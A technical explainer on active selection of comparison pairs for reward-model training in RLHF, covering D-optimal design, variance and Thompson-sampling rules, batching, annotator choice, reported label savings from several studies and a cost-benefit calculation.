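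D-optimal design, a classical method from statistics, selects the pair that most increases log det H, the logarithm of the determinant of H. A larger determinant means a smaller volume of plausible weights. One label adds p(1 − p)zzᵀ to H, so the growth is

log[1 + p(1 − p) · zᵀH⁻¹z].

The formula multiplies the variance of the gap by the Fisher information of the label, so a pair scores highly only if both are large. Half the growth is approximately the expected information gain in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). This approximation treats the reward as linear near the current estimate. Liu and colleagues say in their statistical survey that nobody has fully studied how good the approximation is for deep networks.

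### Why coin-flip pairs waste labels

Choosing the pair whose prediction is closest to 50% works poorly because it treats a known tie like an unexplored pair. Suppose people have compared two equally good answers 1,000 times and split evenly. The prediction is 50%, so the rule ranks this pair as high as one that nobody has compared. With a standard normal prior on each pair's reward gap, one more label on the familiar pair gives about 0.0007 bits of information, while one label on the new pair gives 0.14 bits, nearly 200 times as much. Another label on the tie will leave its prediction near 50%, so the rule can keep selecting it.

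Removing labeled pairs from the pool prevents exact repetition, but similar pairs remain. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) simulated a pool with 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones. The hard pairs had small gaps and differed mostly along a single shared direction. The closeness rule kept selecting them, so it left wide uncertainty in the other directions and did much worse than every other rule.

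People may also deviate from the Bradley-Terry model in ways that affect which comparisons to ask for. Variance and D-optimal design both favour pairs with large differences in features. But Nadagouda and colleagues point out that people give ambiguous answers when two items have almost nothing in common, as well as when they are nearly identical, so their model of human choices includes how confident an answer is likely to be.

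Xing's work on attention implies that no scoring rule can make people notice a flaw they overlook. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) tries to influence people's attention in robot tasks. For each question, the robot specifies which features the person should attend to, then uses expected information gain to choose two movements that differ in those features. The calculation assumes that the person will attend to those features.

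### A guarantee for asking where uncertainty is greatest

The variance rule has a worst-case guarantee, even though it chose poorly in the example. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, use it to choose prompts as well as responses. In each round, they find the prompt and two responses with the largest zᵀH⁻¹z, request a comparison of those responses, and refit the reward model. The final policy picks the response that scores highest under the average of the reward estimates from all rounds.

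The paper's first example shows how choosing prompts at random can fail. Suppose there are N prompts with two responses each, and the first response is always better by the same amount. The difference in features between the two responses is (1, 0) for every prompt except one, where it is (−½, √3/2). The true weights are proportional to (½, √3/2). A random sample of T prompts, with T much smaller than N, will probably miss the unusual prompt. If it does, and all the labels favour the better response, maximum likelihood (with a limit on the length of the weight vector) puts all the weight on the first feature, and the policy chooses the worse response to the unusual prompt.

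Das and colleagues set the gap to log(N − 1), which makes this happen with probability at least 1 − 2T/N. With 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, the probability is at least 98% and the loss on the unusual prompt is 9.2. But they measure loss only on the worst prompt. The average loss over all 10,000 prompts is about 0.0009, so the example matters mainly where a rare failure is serious.

For their own method, they prove that with high probability the loss on the worst prompt is at most of order

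S^(3/2) · d · √(κ/T),

leaving out logarithms. Here d is the number of features, T the number of labels and S a limit on the length of the weight list. κ is the largest possible value of 1/[p(1 − p)], so it is large when some pairs are very uneven. The argument has two steps. The chosen pair always has the greatest uncertainty, so the uncertainty about every other pair is at most as large. And each label reduces the uncertainty in the direction it tests, so the greatest uncertainty cannot stay large for long.

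The number of labels required is proportional to κ, a factor that accounts for asking about pairs whose outcome is nearly certain, like the mixed pair. For a gap of 5, κ is about 150. The corresponding factor in the lemma of Zhu and colleagues was κ². The proof assumes that the reward is linear in features known in advance, that people follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and that the method can ask about any prompt.

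### Stopping once the better response is clear

A bound of this kind is the same for easy and difficult problems. Zhao and Jun wanted one that reflects the actual gaps. They start with a fixed list of pairs and count the labels needed for the reward model to identify the better response in every pair.

For this purpose, the position of a confidence interval matters as well as its width. If the interval for a gap runs from 1 to 5, the better response is already clear, and narrowing the interval would change nothing. If it runs from −0.2 to 0.4, the better response is still in doubt. The difficulty of a problem is then

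ρ* = min over λ of max over pairs z of [zᵀH(λ)⁻¹z / (z·θ*)²],

where λ is the share of labels that each pair receives, H(λ) is the average information per label under that division, and z·θ* is the true gap. The best division makes the hardest pair as easy as possible. For a single pair, ρ* is about 5 when the gap is 1 and about 400 when it is 0.1.

In each round, Zhao and Jun's first method estimates the best division of labels from the current reward model, collects labels accordingly, and drops pairs whose better response has become clear. Apart from logarithmic factors, it needs a number of labels proportional to ρ*, plus further terms for the initial estimates. They also prove a lower bound on the number of labels needed by any method that reliably gets all the pairs right. If no gap exceeds B, the two bounds differ in their dependence on ρ* by at most a factor of 1/[8σ(B)(1 − σ(B))],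 apart from constants and logarithms. This factor is 2.8 for B = 3 and 19 for B = 5. They again assume a linear reward, known features and exact Bradley-Terry choices, and no pair may be an exact tie.

Their second method is simpler. It asks about the pair with the largest value of

half the width of the confidence interval − |estimated gap|.

With intervals of two standard deviations on either side, the values in the example are 0.63 for the headings pair, 2.00 for the humour pair and −0.85 for the mixed pair. A negative value means the interval excludes zero, so the method does not ask for a comparison of the mixed pair.

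This second method has no general guarantee, but Zhao and Jun analyse a case that shows its advantage. There are d pairs, each testing a separate feature, and all the gaps are 1 except the last, which is a small number ε. The variance rule spreads its labels almost evenly across the pairs and needs on the order of d/ε² labels. The second method needs only about d + 1/ε², because it soon stops selecting the clear pairs. With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, the variance rule needs 10,000 labels and the second method needs 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

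Most of the remaining labels go to the pair with the smallest reward gap, where a mistake matters least. If two responses differ in reward by 0.1, a policy that picks the worse one loses only 0.1. Ranking every pair correctly is therefore a more demanding goal than training a good policy.

### Learning only what the policy's choice depends on

Suppose three answers have estimated rewards of 3.0, 2.8 and −1.0, with standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 and independent errors. The variance rule compares the third answer with one of the others, because its reward is the most uncertain. But the third answer has only a 0.6% chance of being better than the first. Finding out for certain which of the first and third answers is better would raise the reward of the chosen answer by 0.003 on average, compared with 0.19 for the first and second.

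Thompson sampling mostly chooses comparisons between answers that might be the best. Its usual form for comparisons draws two reward functions at random from the plausible ones, finds the best answer under each, and has people compare the two answers. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares one such rule, called DTS, with others.

The two draws often rank the same answer higher, and the method then has to draw again. If the estimated gap between two answers is 1 with a standard deviation of 1, this happens 73% of the time. Thompson sampling also doesn't account for how informative a label would be, and it leaves the rewards of poor answers uncertain, which is a drawback if the developer later wants to use the reward model with a different policy.

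In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) draw one reward in each round, train a policy on it, and ask people to compare the new policy's behaviour with that of the previous policy. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the total reward lost over T rounds is at most of order √(κd³T), so the bound on the average loss per round halves when the number of rounds quadruples. The proof assumes that the reward is linear and that the training procedure can find a nearly optimal policy for any reward. For developers who care only about the final policy, another version explores more widely by drawing rewards centred on zero instead of on the current estimate.

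A common alternative is to sample both responses from the current policy. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can fail even when there are only two possible answers. If the starting model hardly ever produces the better one, people may never see it. The policy can then remain at least 1/8 short of the best penalised reward for ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds, where β is the strength of the KL penalty. With β = 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds. The paper adds a bonus to the DPO loss that makes responses typical of the starting model less likely, so that the policy tries others. This approach is called optimism because it favours outputs that might turn out to be good.

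Optimism can still lead to the wrong comparisons. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows this with two examples. In the first, one answer has a reward of 1 and two others have a reward of 0. An optimistic method makes the two poor answers more likely because the difference in reward between each of them and the good answer is uncertain. It then draws both responses from the new policy, so people compare the poor answers with each other, which doesn't reduce that uncertainty. With probability at least 16%, the policy stays at least 0.5 below the best penalised reward for ½ · exp(r_max/β) rounds, where r_max is the largest possible reward. If r_max/β is 10, this is about 11,000 rounds.

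In the second example, methods always compare a new response with one from the starting model, as Xie and colleagues do. If the starting model's typical response is very poor, a good new response and an excellent one will both beat it nearly every time, so it is hard to tell from the labels which of the two is better.

Li and Yan propose comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. The baseline then improves during training, and each comparison gives information about a difference in reward that the next policy depends on. The total loss over T rounds grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), which is close to √T for the small values of β used in practice, and no longer grows exponentially with the range of rewards. However, the analysis assumes that answers share no features, and the bound grows with the square of the number of answers. The analysis therefore supports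 this way of choosing comparisons but gives no usable estimate for text.

### Asking in batches

People take time to answer, so developers send out many comparisons at once. If they score each pair separately and pick the highest-scoring ones, the batch may contain many near-duplicates.

Suppose the pool in the summaries example has plenty of headings pairs and humour pairs, and people can label 100. Humour pairs score higher, so all 100 labels go to them. The standard deviation of the humour weight falls from 1 to 0.20, but the headings weight's stays at 0.32. D-optimal design applied to the whole batch picks 68 humour pairs and 32 headings pairs, which brings both standard deviations to 0.24.

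A developer can plan such a batch before any answers arrive, because the growth of H depends on the predicted probability p, not on which output people choose. After selecting a pair, the program adds that pair's expected contribution to H and rescores the remaining pairs. BatchBALD, a method from general machine learning, applies the same principle to expected information gain by scoring the batch as a whole.

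Finding the best batch exactly would mean checking an enormous number of combinations. Shen and colleagues instead start from the whole pool, estimate how much the determinant would fall without each pair, and keep the pairs whose removal would lower it most. This amounts to scoring each pair by p(1 − p) · zᵀM⁻¹z, where M is the information matrix of the whole pool. Pairs whose directions are common in the pool get lower scores, but two near-duplicates still get almost the same score and may both enter the batch. The practical version of Das and colleagues' method has a similar weakness because it doesn't update its scores while filling a batch.

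In Shen and colleagues' tests, D-optimal design worked better with small batches than with large ones, while the other rules showed no clear trend. Refitting their small reward network on 10,000 labels took only a few minutes, so in practice the speed at which people can answer limits the batch size. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also use optimal design to choose batches of comparisons, so that several people can work at the same time.

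### Starting without labels

Every rule except purely random selection relies on a model, and the first model has not been trained on any labels. If all its weights start at zero, every prediction is 50%. Closeness then cannot rank the pairs, while variance and D-optimal design choose by differences in features alone. The quality of those choices depends on the features, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs an informative representation of the text to begin with. The members of Asghari and colleagues' ensemble can make different predictions before training because they contain different random networks. They chose the pair "positive" and "Neutral." with an untrained ensemble.

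Zhao and Jun's first method begins with a warm-up that spreads labels evenly over the directions in the data. For 100 pairs, 15 features, gaps of up to 1 and a 5% risk of failure, their formula requires more than six million warm-up labels, but they used 75 in a simulation of that size. The guarantee therefore describes how difficulty depends on the gaps, and developers have to choose the length of the warm-up by experiment.

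### Bias from selected data

Choosing comparisons based on earlier answers can bias the win rates calculated from them. Suppose two outputs are equally good, and a developer asks for one comparison, stops if the first output wins, and asks for two more if it loses. The first output's share of wins will be 67% on average, although its true win rate is 50%. Half the time the developer stops after one win, with a share of 100%. The other half, the two extra comparisons raise the share from 0% to an average of 33%.

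Dividing total wins by total labels across many such pairs gives 50% again, so the bias is in the estimates for single pairs. The maximum likelihood formula also stays the same, because the rule for choosing questions depends only on answers already recorded. But standard confidence intervals may be too narrow, because they assume that the questions were fixed in advance.

Zhao and Jun's first method deals with this by collecting a second set of answers to all the questions it has chosen, then fitting the final reward model only to those new answers. This roughly doubles the number of labels. Their practical version skips this step and uses every label.

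Choosing which pairs to label causes two further problems. If the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, the fitted reward depends on how often people compare each pair, as described earlier, so a different selection rule can produce a different ranking even with unlimited labels. Accuracy on the selected pairs also doesn't show how well the model does on typical ones, because the selected pairs may be unusually close or unusual in content. A developer therefore needs to test the model on a separate random sample of labelled pairs.

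### Choosing whom to ask

Annotators differ in reliability, so a developer can choose the annotator along with the question. Liu and colleagues describe a model in which annotator j chooses the first output with probability σ(β_jΔ), where a higher β_j means more consistent choices. As with the attention multiplier, the information in a label is β_j² · p(1 − p), with p = σ(β_jΔ). A joint rule scores every pair of question and annotator and picks the pair with the highest score.

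When two outputs are tied, a label from an annotator with β = 0.5 gives a quarter as much information about the gap as a label from one with β = 1, so it is the better buy if it costs less than a quarter as much. When the gap is very wide, the less consistent annotator's label can be more informative. At a gap of 4, the information is 0.026 for β = 0.5 and 0.018 for β = 1, because the more consistent annotator almost never chooses the worse output.

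Many methods assume that a person is equally reliable on every topic. Liu and colleagues describe a D-optimal method that lets reliability vary with the type of conversation, so that a programmer might judge code and a nurse might judge medical advice. The developer must then estimate more reliabilities from the same labels.

All this assumes that annotators share one reward and differ only in how consistently they follow it. If they want different things, choosing the most consistent people also decides whose preferences the reward model learns. For example, it would favor someone who always prefers the longer answer. A developer can limit this effect by fixing each group's share of the questions and choosing questions within those shares.

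### Whether to ask the same question again

Many projects have three people judge each pair and keep only the majority vote. If each person chooses the first output with probability p, the majority does so with probability 3p² − 2p³. When the two outputs have equal reward, the Fisher information of the vote is 0.56, compared with 0.75 for three separate labels, so the vote keeps 75% of the information. It keeps 62% at a reward gap of 1 and only 17% at a gap of 3, because the few people who choose the worse output are usually outvoted. Recording all three answers avoids this loss at no extra labeling cost.

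Even then, a reward model usually learns less from three labels on one pair than from one label on each of three different pairs. In the summaries example, a first label on the humour pair increases log det H by 0.22, a second by 0.18 and a third by 0.15. A label on the headings pair would add only 0.025, so repeating the humour pair is worthwhile here, but a real pool is likely to contain other pairs that test humour along with something else.

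Repeating questions also measures directly how often people agree with each other and with themselves, which single labels cannot do. If people agree about 71% of the time, a second label on 900 randomly chosen pairs measures the agreement rate to within three percentage points. In a dataset of 60,000 comparisons, that adds only 1.5% to the number of labels. The repeated pairs need to be chosen at random, because a scoring rule that favours close pairs would make people look less consistent than they are.

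## How many labels active querying saves

Researchers usually report the benefit of active querying as the number of labels a method needs with random pairs divided by the number it needs to perform equally well with selected pairs. Published ratios range from about one (no saving) to more than ten. The largest ratios come from experiments that changed several things at once. Some of these also switched from offline collection, where people compare only the starting policy's outputs, to online collection, where they compare outputs of the policy as it improves.

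### Early results

Christiano and colleagues used active querying in 2017. They generated many pairs of clips, had each member of an ensemble predict which clip a person would prefer, and asked about the pairs on which the predictions varied most. In tests with simulated labels, this rule had no consistent advantage over choosing pairs at random, and it did worse on some tasks.

Another of their tests had a clearer result. When they collected every label at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and the policy learned odd behaviour. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. Collecting labels throughout training improved results more reliably than choosing which pairs to label.

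In 2024, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* reported large savings in labels for a language model. Gemini Nano, a small model from Google, generated 100 responses to each prompt, and a selection rule picked two of them for comparison. A reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro simulated the human choices. The learned reward model then picked the best of 100 responses to each new prompt, and the simulator compared these picks with Gemini Nano's ordinary responses to measure progress. The paper tested three selection rules against the usual practice of comparing two random responses.

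- Boltzmann exploration favours responses that the current reward model scores highly, and ignores uncertainty.
- Infomax picks the pair whose choice probability varies most across an ensemble.
- Double Thompson sampling, described earlier, compares responses that might be the best.

Double Thompson sampling did best, needing about 3,000 labels to match the performance of random pairs after 30,000. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind, perhaps because it kept querying responses that earlier labels had shown to be poor.

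The test favored rules for choosing pairs that compare good responses with each other, because the reward model had to find the best of 100 responses, and two random responses are both in the top ten less than 1% of the time. Boltzmann exploration, which uses no uncertainty estimates, also did better than choosing pairs at random, so part of the saving came from comparing better responses.

### A tenfold saving with a larger model

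Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a much larger test in 2026. They trained a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma on 200,000 different prompts, with one comparison for each, and evaluated it on another 1,000. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices simulated the human comparisons. It scored the two responses and chose one at random with the Bradley-Terry probability. The evaluation measured the average probability that this simulator would choose the trained policy's response over the starting model's.

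| Method | Responses compared | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Two random responses from the starting policy | Fit the reward model to all labels, then train the policy |
| Periodic | Two random responses from the latest policy | Retrain both from the start after every 25,600 labels |
| Online | Two random responses out of 16 from the current policy | Adjust both after every 64 labels |
| Information-directed | The two of 16 responses whose choice probability varies most across the ensemble | Adjust both after every 64 labels |

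With fewer than 20,000 labels, the information-directed method matched the win rate that the offline method reached with 200,000.

The fairest test of query selection is the comparison between the online and information-directed methods. They train the policy in the same way, but one queries a random pair and the other queries the most disputed pair. Their reward models also differ in the network that turns features into a score, but Asghari and colleagues found that the larger network did not help the other methods. The information-directed method did better, which is good evidence that selection helped. Asghari and colleagues describe the gains from online learning and from selection as enormous, but the only ratio they give, the tenfold saving, is for the two combined.

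The advantage of online over offline training also has several causes. The offline policy trained on two random responses to each prompt, while the online policy also trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses, and on an extra batch of prompts after every round of labels. These additions make more use of the reward model without requiring more labels.

Online training also needed a correction to remain stable. The policy update makes a response more or less likely in proportion to p − ½, where p is the predicted probability that the response beats its alternative. With this rule, performance rose and then collapsed. Adding a small positive constant to p − ½, which Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge, prevented the collapse. They also tried updating the policy online without a reward model, which did somewhat better than offline training but much worse than their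 online method.

Most developers would save less than these figures suggest, because they collect labels in several rounds and so already get part of the benefit of online learning. The periodic method represents this practice, but its first round covers 25,600 labels, so at 20,000 labels it is still the same as the offline method. Updating after every 64 labels would also be hard to organise with human labellers. Collecting 20,000 labels this way takes 313 rounds, whereas the contract that Lambert describes has about six weekly deliveries.

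### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that their method would need only a million labels to match offline training on a billion. This thousandfold gain is an extrapolation. They fitted the formula

w(n) = 1 − ½(n/a)^(−b)

to the win rates w of each method, where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants. Setting two such curves equal shows that the projection depends mainly on the ratio of their exponents b. For the gain to grow from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, the exponent of the information-directed method must be about 2.2 times that of the offline method. If the ratio were 1.5, the gain at a million labels would be about 70, and if it were 1, the gain would stay at 10.

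A billion labels is also 5,000 times the size of the largest offline dataset in the experiment. The formula assumes that win rates keep rising towards 100%, but the curves in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* appeared to level off. The paper attributes this to the limited capacity of its reward models.

### Savings in robot tasks

Labels are especially hard to collect when a person has to physically try each option. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Park and Collins (2026) consider assistive robots such as exoskeletons, where a user tries a new control setting and says whether it is better than the previous one. The program has to learn both how settings affect the user's body and which effects the user prefers.

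Researchers simulated 30 users, each with a different reward based on eight measured outcomes, and counted the comparisons needed to predict preferences with 10% error. They assumed two minutes per comparison.

| Selection rule | Comparisons needed | Time for one user |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 958 | 31.9 hours |
| Mutual information | 563 | 18.8 hours |
| Boundary lookahead | 413 | 13.8 hours |

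Mutual information is another name for expected information gain. Boundary lookahead estimates how much a new trial would reduce the uncertainty about a group of other settings that the user might or might not prefer to the current one. It cut the number of comparisons by 57%, but nearly 14 hours is still a long time for one person to spend making them.

The number of comparisons needed depends heavily on how hard the test pairs are. These figures come from a test set drawn equally from four ranges of reward gap, including very small gaps. When Park and Collins left out the pairs with the smallest gaps, boundary lookahead reached 10% error after about 50 comparisons.

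With the largest number of outcomes Park and Collins tested, the mutual information rule needed more comparisons than random selection. They suggest that the rule favored regions with so little data that the plausible rewards differed widely, even where resolving those differences gave little information about other choices.

Zhou and Biyik tested choosing pairs by expected information gain with five kinds of reward model on their 12 simulated control tasks. For each kind, they compared these pairs with random ones over 60 simulated labels. The score measures how well the model predicted unseen choices throughout learning.

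| Reward model | Improvement from selection | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Monte Carlo sampling of the last layer | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| Preference EKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Selection helped the ensemble most, but the method of learning from the labels mattered more here than the choice of pairs. Preference EKF scored 0.05 higher than the ensemble when both used selected pairs. Even with random pairs, it would have scored about 0.04 higher than the ensemble with selected pairs.

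The selection rule mattered too. When Zhou and Biyik selected pairs by ensemble disagreement or by how unpredictable the choice was, the two best reward models did no better than with random pairs. Robot policies trained on the different reward models all performed about equally well, even though some of the models made better predictions than others.

### Selecting pairs for language models

Zhao and Jun tested selection rules on real human choices from HH-RLHF, revealing a pair's label only when a rule selected that pair. They trained a linear reward on the fixed features of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, in batches of 50 labels, and repeated the experiment 50 times. Their own rule favours pairs whose better response is still in doubt. The reward trained on those pairs predicted held-out choices more accurately than rewards trained on pairs selected at random or by four other rules.

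D-optimal design, which selects pairs by their Fisher information, did well early on but then improved little. The closeness rule started slowly but had almost caught up with the best rule by the end. Zhao and Jun say that D-optimal design led early and then stagnated because it ignores the labels. However, the version they describe weights each pair by the model's current predictions, which depend on the labels.

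They also used the reward models to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and judged the picks with two larger reward models. Their rule did better than every alternative at all three label budgets, but its lead over D-optimal design was small, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

These results come from a linear layer on fixed features. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) extends the variance rule to a whole language model by using the policy as the reward model, as DPO does. For each response, it computes the gradient of the reward, which is how much the score would change with a small change in each weight. It then picks the pair whose difference in gradients is least like those of pairs already selected.

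Full gradients would be too large to store, so they compute gradients only for a small set of added weights and compress each gradient to, for example, 8,192 numbers. They also rescale all gradients to the same magnitude, because long responses tend to have smaller gradients and the rule would otherwise favour short ones.

Lin and colleagues report that ActiveDPO outperformed earlier selection methods across several language models and preference datasets. Its theory assumes a very wide, fully connected network, but they argue that the conclusions extend to the transformers that language models use. Like the variance rule for linear rewards, ActiveDPO does not account for how predictable the answer is.

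*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) selects pairs on which the policy's implicit reward makes a confident prediction. A label that contradicts this prediction changes the policy a lot. The selected pairs included many confident mistakes, while the predictions for random pairs were spread fairly evenly. This rule works only if the model is overconfident, because labels on pairs where one response really is much better carry little information about the reward gap.

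### When random pairs do as well

A later test of this approach found no significant benefit. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters using online DPO. The active method first chose the prompts on which the model's responses were least predictable, then the response pairs with the widest gap in implicit reward. The tests covered helpfulness, harmlessness and instruction following, and several AI models supplied the labels.

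Active and random selection both had win rates between 50 and 60%, with no significant difference, when Qwen3 1.7B was the policy and a strong Skywork reward model was the judge. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, active selection did worse than random. Active selection also showed no advantage in the results with other GPT-5 models and the 7-billion-parameter policy.

DeBERTa, a small, weak reward model, produced win rates above 90%, but some of the resulting policies lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Active selection prevented such losses in one setting, where Oh and colleagues trained Gemma 2B for harmlessness. With random pairs, accuracy fell by an average of 12 points with DeBERTa as the judge and 10 with another judge. With selected pairs, accuracy hardly changed. The results with random pairs varied enormously between runs because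 a few runs collapsed, so the average is not a good estimate of a typical run.

Oh and colleagues attribute the lack of benefit mainly to strong pretrained models. Such a model already has most of the knowledge and skills it needs, so it mainly has to learn a style from the labels. If nearly every pair of its responses gives some information about that style, a random pair is almost as useful as a selected one.

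The selection rule may be another reason, because neither of its two measures estimates epistemic uncertainty. A model's responses may be unpredictable because a prompt has many good answers, even if the reward of each is well known. A wide reward gap means the model is confident, so the label is informative only if that confidence is misplaced. The study therefore does not test ensembles or expected information gain, and Oh and colleagues acknowledge that other rules might do better.

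The number of candidates also limits what selection can achieve. Four responses to a prompt give six pairs, and 16 responses give 120. Suppose the information in a label varies from pair to pair according to an exponential distribution, in which most pairs are worth less than average and a few are worth much more. If the pairs were independent, the best of six would be worth 2.5 times the average, and the best of 120 would be worth 5.4 times. The real advantage would be smaller, because pairs that share a response are not independent and no rule identifies the best pair perfectly.

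Finally, a small improvement in win rate can hide a real saving in labels. If training with random pairs raises the win rate only from 50% to 55%, a method that learns twice as fast may end up a point or two higher, which is hard to detect with a few runs. Measuring how many labels each method needs to reach the same win rate would be more sensitive, but it requires results at many label budgets.

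### The limits of simulated annotators

Most of the evidence for large savings comes from simulated annotators that follow the Bradley-Terry model. The reward models use the same formula, so their estimates of how informative a label will be are based on a correct model of how the annotators choose. Real people also make mistakes that depend on the pair, overlook details and disagree about what they want.

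Simulated annotators can be less consistent than people. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, the simulator gave the same answer twice only 62% of the time on average, less than the 71% agreement between experts in two of the datasets described earlier. Unlike human errors, though, the simulator's errors don't fall mainly on certain kinds of pairs.

Such errors can cancel the benefit of selection, because pairs that are hard for a model may also be hard for people. Suppose that selected pairs would give three times as much information as random ones if nobody made mistakes. If people flip 10% of labels on random pairs and 30% on selected pairs, labels near a tie keep 64% of their information on random pairs and 16% on selected pairs. A selected label then gives three-quarters as much information as a random one.

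Robotics researchers often generate labels from a hand-written reward formula, so the simulated annotator always prefers the behaviour with the higher score. The formula may be a poor guide to what people want. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025) found that such formulas for drone flight agreed with human judgement only 60.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Part of the disagreement may be ordinary human inconsistency. Even so, a method that learns the formula quickly may learn a person's preferences more slowly.

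The few tests with human labels gave mixed results. Zhao and Jun found a benefit on HH-RLHF. When Zhou and Biyik replaced their simulated labels with choices from a crowd, none of their five reward models did better with selected pairs than with random ones. Both experiments used labels that people had already given. Park and Collins have not yet tried their method on real users, who might tire or change their minds during hours of questions.

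### Labels saved and computing time spent

Active selection saves money only if the labels it saves cost more than the extra computing. In experiments by Oh and colleagues, one round of selecting pairs and updating the policy took about 20.2 times as long with active selection as with random pairs.

Let L be the price of a label and C the computing cost per label with random pairs, and suppose that computing costs rise in proportion to time. If active selection needs only 1/k as many labels, it is cheaper overall when

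L > C · (20.2 − k)/(k − 1).

| Reduction in labels | k | A label must cost at least |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 76 times C |
| 50% | 2 | 18 times C |
| 80% | 5 | 3.8 times C |
| 90% | 10 | 1.1 times C |

If computing costs five cents per label when pairs are chosen at random, active querying that halves the number of labels saves money once a label costs more than about 91 cents. Labels from another AI model may cost less than that. A comparison that takes an expert an hour, as in GDPval, costs far more, so even a 20% reduction would be worthwhile.

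The extra computing is sometimes smaller. With Zhou and Biyik's small networks, Preference EKF took 12.1 minutes with selection and 9.9 minutes without. In Asghari and colleagues' experiment, the online method generated 16 responses per prompt even when it picked the pair to compare at random, so choosing the most disputed pair added only the work of training and running the ensemble's small networks.
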